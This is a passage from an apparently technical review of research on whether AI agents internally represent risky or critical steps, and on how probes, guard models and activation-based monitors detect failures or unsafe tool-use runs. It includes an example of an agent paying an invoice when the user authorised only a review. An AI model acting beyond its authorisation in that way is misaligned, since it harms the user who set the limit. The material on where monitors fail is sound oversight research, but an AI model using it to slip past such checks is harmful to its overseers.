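where τ, which was 1 in the main tests, controls how much the highest scores dominate. Suppose one pedestrian scores 4 and nine other elements score −4. The ordinary average is −3.2, which would give a warning level of 0.04, but the formula gives 0.85. One serious threat can therefore raise the alarm on a crowded street.

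The table compares the probe with the best of three monitors that use the networks' outputs, such as their plans and predictions for other road users. The ranking score is the probability that a monitor rates a random moment before a failure as riskier than a random ordinary moment, so guessing would give 0.5. The last two columns show the share of failures that had a warning in the preceding two seconds, with each monitor's false alarms limited to 5 per cent of ordinary moments.

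| Driving network | Ranking: probe | Ranking: best other monitor | Failures caught: probe | Failures caught: best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 72.5% | 57.3% |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 71.3% | 73.9% |

The probe ranked moments by risk better for all three networks, but UniAD was the only one for which it caught clearly more failures. Its average warning time was between 0.7 and 1.2 seconds, counting missed failures as zero. The ranking scores stayed between 0.81 and 0.92 on another 220 routes, so the probe hadn't just memorised the original ones.

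Much of the useful information came from the representation of the car itself. When Liang and colleagues retrained the DriveTransformer probe without it, the share of failures caught fell from 49.7 to 31.0 per cent. When they instead retrained the probe without the representation of other road users, the share stayed at about 50 per cent. This is consistent with the probe detecting what the agent is about to do, which affects how much danger it is in. But the representation of the car also covers its motion, and a probe that detected mainly high speed might give similar results.

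Liang and colleagues show that these networks' activations contain early signs of failure, but not that the networks represent them as danger. Comparing their probe with one trained on the raw sensor data, an untrained network's activations or shuffled labels would help to settle this, but they didn't make these comparisons. They also didn't alter the activations to see whether the car would drive differently, and they acknowledge that causal claims would need such interventions.

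### The monitor's knowledge and the agent's

A monitor can predict an agent's failures without access to the agent's activations. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, October 2026) includes a detector that estimates risk from a robot arm's camera images. An existing image network, separate from the robot's policy, turned each image into features for the detector. The detector was trained on recordings of successful and failed attempts. In failed attempts, the target for its risk estimate rose steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

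The main score in their tests rewards early warnings and penalises false alarms:

score = ½ × (average credit for failed attempts + share of successful attempts without an alarm).

A monitor gets a credit of 0.6 for flagging a failure 40 per cent of the way through, and no credit for missing one. A monitor scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm or if it always raises one at the start.

On simulated tasks with a robot policy called OpenVLA, the camera-only detector scored 0.671, while SAFE-MLP, a monitor trained on OpenVLA's internal activations, scored 0.622. A simpler detector that averaged the image network's features also scored higher than SAFE-MLP, at 0.635. With another policy, π₀, the camera-only detector and SAFE-MLP were about level, at 0.750 and 0.758. In these tests, access to the agent's activations gave little or no advantage.

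Liu and colleagues also trained a predictor that uses the robot's next planned movements as well as the camera image. It scored 0.683 with OpenVLA. Its score fell to 0.618 when they gave it movements from another attempt at the same task, so it was using information about what the robot was about to do in the current attempt. But it still calculated the risk outside the robot's network.

The camera-only detector learned what failure looks like from labelled recordings, so it doesn't show that the robot knows it is about to drop a cup. A probe also learns from labelled failures, but because it reads the agent's activations, we can be tempted to credit the agent with what the probe has learned. Liang and colleagues' probe might have found signs of a difficult junction that the driving network never treats as dangerous, much as the camera-only detector finds a badly placed gripper.

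Researchers can tell these cases apart by altering the activations. Altering the features inside the camera-only detector can't affect the robot, because the robot doesn't use them. The activations that Liang and colleagues' probe reads belong to the driving network, so altering them could change how the car drives. A researcher could shift them along the probe's risk direction on an empty road and check whether the car slows down more than it does after random changes of the same size. If the car uses this information, shifting them the opposite way just before it would normally brake for a pedestrian should make it brake later. If neither change has any effect, the probe may still be a useful alarm, but there would be no evidence that the car uses the information the probe detects.

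## Do language-model agents recognise high-stakes steps, and do they act on it?

A language-model agent reads its instructions and a record of the task so far, then writes its next action as text, such as a search query or a command. Many of these agents run without a critic, so an observer has no Q-values to read and can't compute an action gap.

Suppose an agent has to tidy a customer database, and its next command could either archive the old records or delete them. An observer would want to know whether the agent recognises that a wrong deletion would do serious harm, and whether this affects the command it writes.

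### Estimating value without a critic

The most direct method is to sample continuations. A researcher fixes the next action, lets the agent finish the task C times, and averages the final rewards:

Q̂(s,a) = (1/C) Σ R_c,

where R_c is the reward from continuation c. Shen and colleagues found critical states for their search agents in much this way. With enough samples the estimate is reliable, but each one requires a whole run, and the researcher needs a copy of the environment that can go back to the same point. Rare disasters are easy to miss. If deleting the records causes serious harm one time in 100, there is a two-in-three chance that 40 continuations will include no such case.

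The second method is to train a probe on the model's activations. The probe is fast enough to use at every step, but the researcher needs access to the activations and a set of labels, which often come from sampled continuations. The third is to ask the model how much depends on its next action. This takes little compute and works even if the developer keeps the activations private, but the answer may be wrong or have no influence on what the model does.

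Sampling measures what is at stake for the agent, whether or not the agent recognises it. A probe or a question may show that the model has this information, but researchers also have to examine the model's choices to find out whether it uses the information.

### When the activations favour a better action

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared probe results with the models' choices in three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. It studied agents that go back and forth between the same actions even after seeing information that should change what they do.

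In the navigation task, Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 map. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every cell it has seen. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 13 per cent of the maps and repeated a back-and-forth pattern on 81 per cent. The other two models reached the goal on 55 and 58 per cent. The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the reward runs from 0 to 1 depending on how well the purchase matches the instructions. The models' average rewards were between 0.25 and 0.51.

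Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move in Grid as

value(s,a) = −(shortest distance to the goal after move a),

measured on the map seen so far, with unseen cells treated as free. This is the value for an agent that takes the shortest known route afterwards, which these agents often don't. In WebShop, the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product from 40 continuations under the model's own policy.

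They then trained linear probes on activations recorded before the model began writing its answer. In Grid, the probe estimated the values of all four moves. In WebShop, it compared the activations for two products listed in the prompt and predicted which was worth more. The table shows the percentage of tested states in which the probe and the model's own choice were each right.

| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
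|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

In Grid, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B identified the best move in 98 per cent of states, but the model chose that move in only 41 per cent. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation.

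The probe may have computed part of the answer itself. It remained accurate where a known obstacle forces a detour, so it wasn't relying only on the straight-line direction to the goal. But the prompt contains the whole known map, and a probe trained directly on that map would be a stricter control. The WebShop labels are also noisy. If every continuation earned 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average rewards for two equally good products would typically differ by about 0.1 after 40 continuations each. Some choices counted as wrong may therefore not have lowered the agent's expected reward.

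### Changing the value and watching the choice

Luo and colleagues next altered the activations to see whether the models' choices would change. They first shifted the activations along the probe's direction, just enough to change the decoded values by a set amount. This had little effect on which actions the models preferred.

Their alternative, Natural Value Transport (NVT), starts from the way activations change when values change. For Grid, they wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was free in one prompt and blocked in the other. They recorded the difference in activations, Δh, and in decoded values, Δv, for each pair. They then fitted a matrix B that minimises

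Σ w‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²,

where w is the weight of each pair and the last term keeps the entries of B small. To change the values by δv, they add Bδv to the activations.

This can differ from the probe's direction. Suppose a network has two units, where the first unit's activation is the value plus an unrelated signal and the second's is that signal alone. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the value rises by 1, only the first unit changes, so the natural direction is (1, 0). Pushing along the probe's direction also changes the second unit, which doesn't depend on the value.

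Luo and colleagues measured the effect of each edit by how much it raised

log π(a⁺|s) − log π(a⁻|s),

where a⁺ is the action the probe favours and a⁻ is the alternative. NVT raised this preference more consistently than the other edits, mainly in the later layers. The probe's direction, scaled up to the same size as the NVT edit, worked in some layers but not in a consistent pattern across tasks. Random directions and shuffled versions of NVT did not reproduce its effect consistently either, so the size of the edit alone can't explain it. In Grid, however, the edit comes from prompts that differ by an obstacle, so it may tell the later layers about a blocked cell as well as a less valuable move.

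Finally, they used the probe to pick the better action at each step and NVT to push the model towards it. On 100 Grid test maps, successes rose from 14 to 30 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58 to 64 for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 59 to 68 for Qwen2.5-32B. Part of this gain may have come from the Grid program, which also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the valid move that the probe rated highest. Average WebShop reward rose from 0.473 to 0.501 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.417 to 0.458 for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 0.358 to 0.452 for Qwen2.5-32B.

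The models' choices therefore respond to changes associated with value, but normally follow the decoded values only loosely. The probe could identify the best move in almost every state, yet Qwen2.5-7B failed on 70 of the 100 maps even with steering.

Neither task tests whether an agent recognises danger. A wrong move in Grid usually wastes a step or two, and a shopper who opens the wrong product page can go back. The probes were also tested on whether they ranked actions correctly, and a correct ranking doesn't show how much is at stake. Archiving may rank above deleting whether deleting would lose one duplicate record or the whole database.

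### What models believe, say and do

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) also compared models' activations with their stated answers. Three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, played a poker game with hidden cards, repeated two-action games against a fixed opponent, and The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know the secret word. The researchers used linear probes to estimate hidden facts about each game from the models' activations, and separately asked the models for the same facts.

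The readings from activations were more accurate than the stated answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers compared the activations with the model's representations of the possible words instead of training a probe. So a model's stated judgement can leave out information that a probe can find.

To test whether the models used this information, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the payoff a player would get by acting on the probe's estimate of the opponent's next move. Suppose action A yields 6 if the opponent also plays A and nothing otherwise, while action B always yields 3. If the probe estimates a 70 per cent chance that the opponent will play A, then A has an expected payoff of 4.2 and is the better choice. In the repeated games, acting on the probe's estimate would have yielded more than the model's own play in about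 95 per cent of cases. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34 per cent of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96 per cent of what remained. Acting on the models' stated estimates would also have yielded more than their own play.

This is good evidence that the models neglected useful information, but weaker evidence that they had already worked it out. The estimate is of how often the opponent plays each action, and the prompt lists the opponent's past moves. A probe trained on the game record estimated this almost as well as one trained on the activations. The game-record probe stayed near chance on two harder questions, the game's equilibrium (strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone) and the opponent's type, so the activations add more information there.

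Sobotka and colleagues also steered the model's activations towards a chosen belief and checked whether its play moved towards how it plays when that belief is true. In the repeated games, this happened in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The rate was close to chance for gpt-oss in poker and for all the models in The Chameleon. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions much more, but did not consistently raise their payoffs. Part of the problem was a bias towards whichever action was labelled A.

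These beliefs are about opponents rather than risk, but the results suggest that a common remedy, telling an agent that its next step is critical, may change what it does without improving its choice. The gap may narrow in more capable models. In GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

### Runs that go wrong and tasks that are hard

The closest language-model counterpart to a danger estimate is a prediction of whether the current run will fail. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a Llama-2-7B agent to make this prediction. The agent attempted simple science experiments in ScienceWorld and household chores in ALFWorld, both text-based simulations.

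The researchers labelled each step by sampling continuations from it, averaging their rewards, and comparing that average with the averages for known successful and failing steps. A step counted as a success if its average was typical of the successes and untypical of the failures, and as a failure if the reverse was true. They set the thresholds so that each kind of labelling error would happen at most 10 per cent of the time. Steps that fit both groups or neither get no label, so the data for the probes leave out the most doubtful cases.

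Between steps 2 and 10, probes in the reported layers were right 83 to 100 per cent of the time on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and 60 to 95 per cent in ALFWorld. The test sets seem to have been small, since every ALFWorld score is a multiple of 5 per cent, as it would be with 20 cases per step. Kaur and colleagues also steered the agent's activations towards success at step 3, which raised accuracy in ScienceWorld by only 1.1 per cent. They call the steering results preliminary.

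In ALFWorld, the probes were most accurate at step 2, when the agent had hardly done anything. Probes that detected mistakes in the run would normally become more accurate as mistakes accumulated. A probe could do well at step 2 by detecting which chores are harder.

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on other agents, most of which write software. Researchers often judge failure predictors by the same kind of ranking score as Liang and colleagues' driving probe. Here the score measures how often a predictor rates a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance. But the two runs usually come from different tasks, so a predictor can score well by identifying the harder task, without using any information from either run.

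In one example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves the first task in nine runs and the second in one. A predictor assigns a risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second. Its ranking score is 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.5 within either task, because all ten runs of a task get the same estimate.

In general,

pooled score = w × within-task score + (1 − w) × score across different tasks or models,

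where w is the share of comparisons that involve the same model and the same task. In the researchers' data, w was less than 0.0007. They therefore collected repeated attempts by the same model at the same task and compared only the successes and failures within each group. The table shows results for 80,036 runs of a coding agent using three Llama-3 models.

| Information given to the predictor | Pooled score | Within-task score |
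|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only the model's failure rate on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The best pooled score belongs to a predictor that never sees the run it is judging.

Activations didn't help much in predicting whether an attempt would succeed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on two open models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times, reading four layers after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. The average within-task score was 0.513 for the first model and 0.509 for the second. The probes scored 1.000 when the researchers added a feature that gave away the outcome, so the method worked in principle. The activations also carried other information, including which software project the task came from. For the first model, the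 data rule out within-task scores of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal.

Hard tasks do put an agent in more danger, so a probe that detects them can help an operator decide which tasks to give the agent. But it can't show that the current attempt has gone wrong, which a supervisor needs to know before stopping it. When the researchers replayed recorded runs of the first model under fixed computing budgets, stopping runs early helped only once the within-task score reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

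A low within-task score early on may also mean that the attempts do not yet differ in risk. Two attempts at the same task can be equally likely to fail after three turns, with the outcome decided by a choice at turn 15. Sampling continuations from both at turn three would show whether this is the case. If their success rates are the same, even a perfect estimate of risk would be the same for both attempts.

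The within-task signal grew as a run went on and tended to be stronger for weaker models. Across 17 models, the weakest had a within-task score of 0.832, while the two strongest scored 0.444 and 0.490. Kaur and colleagues studied a fairly weak model, so their probes may have picked up some real signs that a run was failing. Comparing repeated attempts at the same chore would show how much of their accuracy came from such signs.

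### Reading the risk of a finished run

A run can also succeed at its task and still be unsafe. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to check an invoice and pays it. The supplier and amount are correct and no single message looks harmful, but the user authorised only a review.

Jiao and Anderson describe ToolEmu, Agent-SafetyBench and AgentHarm as benchmarks that test whether agents behave unsafely while using tools, and R-Judge as one that tests whether a model can recognise the risk in a recorded interaction. The TraceSafe and ATBench benchmarks cover whole sequences of tool calls, including risks that only become apparent over several steps.

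Many developers rely on guard models, separate language models that label text as safe or unsafe. Jiao and Anderson tested three of them on pairs of runs from TraceSafe. The runs in each pair had identical messages and final actions, and differed only in that one left out information from the description of the tool the agent called, which made the call unsafe. The guard models' outputs rated the unsafe run as riskier no more often than chance.

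A linear reading of activations ranked up to 94 per cent of the pairs correctly in the guards and up to 98 per cent in general-purpose language models. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, its accuracy fell to near chance, so the activations reflect a problem with the particular action, not just a gap somewhere in the prompt. Task difficulty can't explain the result either, because the two runs in a pair are otherwise the same.

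The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output. Its direction was almost unrelated to the direction for openly harmful content, such as a request for help with a crime, so a monitor trained on one kind of risk may miss the other.

Jiao and Anderson then built a monitor, TACIT, from activation readings. They tested it on six benchmarks using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights performance on safe and unsafe runs equally. The best guard model averaged 62.3, and a linear probe on a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 80.7. But when they left each benchmark out of the training data in turn, the probe averaged 62.6, against 61.1 for the best guard. The most refined version of TACIT reached 65.7. Much of the probe's original advantage seems to depend on training on similar examples.

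In these tests, a language model reads a complete run that it did not produce. The same model might not recognise the risk when it is deciding whether to pay the invoice itself. The study also did not test whether the model's activations would affect that decision.

### Judging a step in hindsight

Language models can also judge steps in words after a run is over. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) turns such comments into numbers. To find critical states, it estimates the advantage of each action,

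A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

For each state in a run, a language model reads everything that happened from then on and writes feedback about what the agent should have done. The researchers add the feedback to the agent's prompt and measure how its action probabilities change. If π₀ is the policy before the feedback and π′ the policy after it, the method assumes that

A(s,a) = β log(π′(a|s) / π₀(a|s)) + a constant for that state,

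where β sets the scale.

The test environment, Key-Door, is a single row of cells with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right. The agent starts without the key, so it has to go left first. Suppose it initially goes left with probability 0.3, and feedback about the key raises this to 0.8. The log ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.98 for going left and −1.25 for going right, so with β = 1 the estimated difference in value is 2.2. If the feedback had left the probabilities unchanged, the estimated difference would be zero.

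The environment is simple enough for the researchers to calculate the true advantages. The method came close to them with about 10 sampled runs, while averaging the rewards of sampled runs took about 1,000 to reach similar accuracy. The method needs fewer runs because the language model already knows about keys and doors, which appear throughout its training text. It would know less about an unfamiliar company's database command, which might be rare or absent there.

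The paper also proves that for any change in policy, some reward function exists that would make the change an improvement. This includes changes caused by bad feedback: if a comment persuaded the agent to run past the key, some reward function would still make that the right choice. The proof therefore can't show whether the estimates match the real stakes. That has to be tested, as the researchers did in Key-Door.

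Even accurate feedback of this kind is not evidence that the agent recognised a critical step when it reached it, because the model that writes the feedback already knows how the run ended. After the customer records are gone, it is easy to identify the command that deleted them, but the agent had to judge that command before running it.
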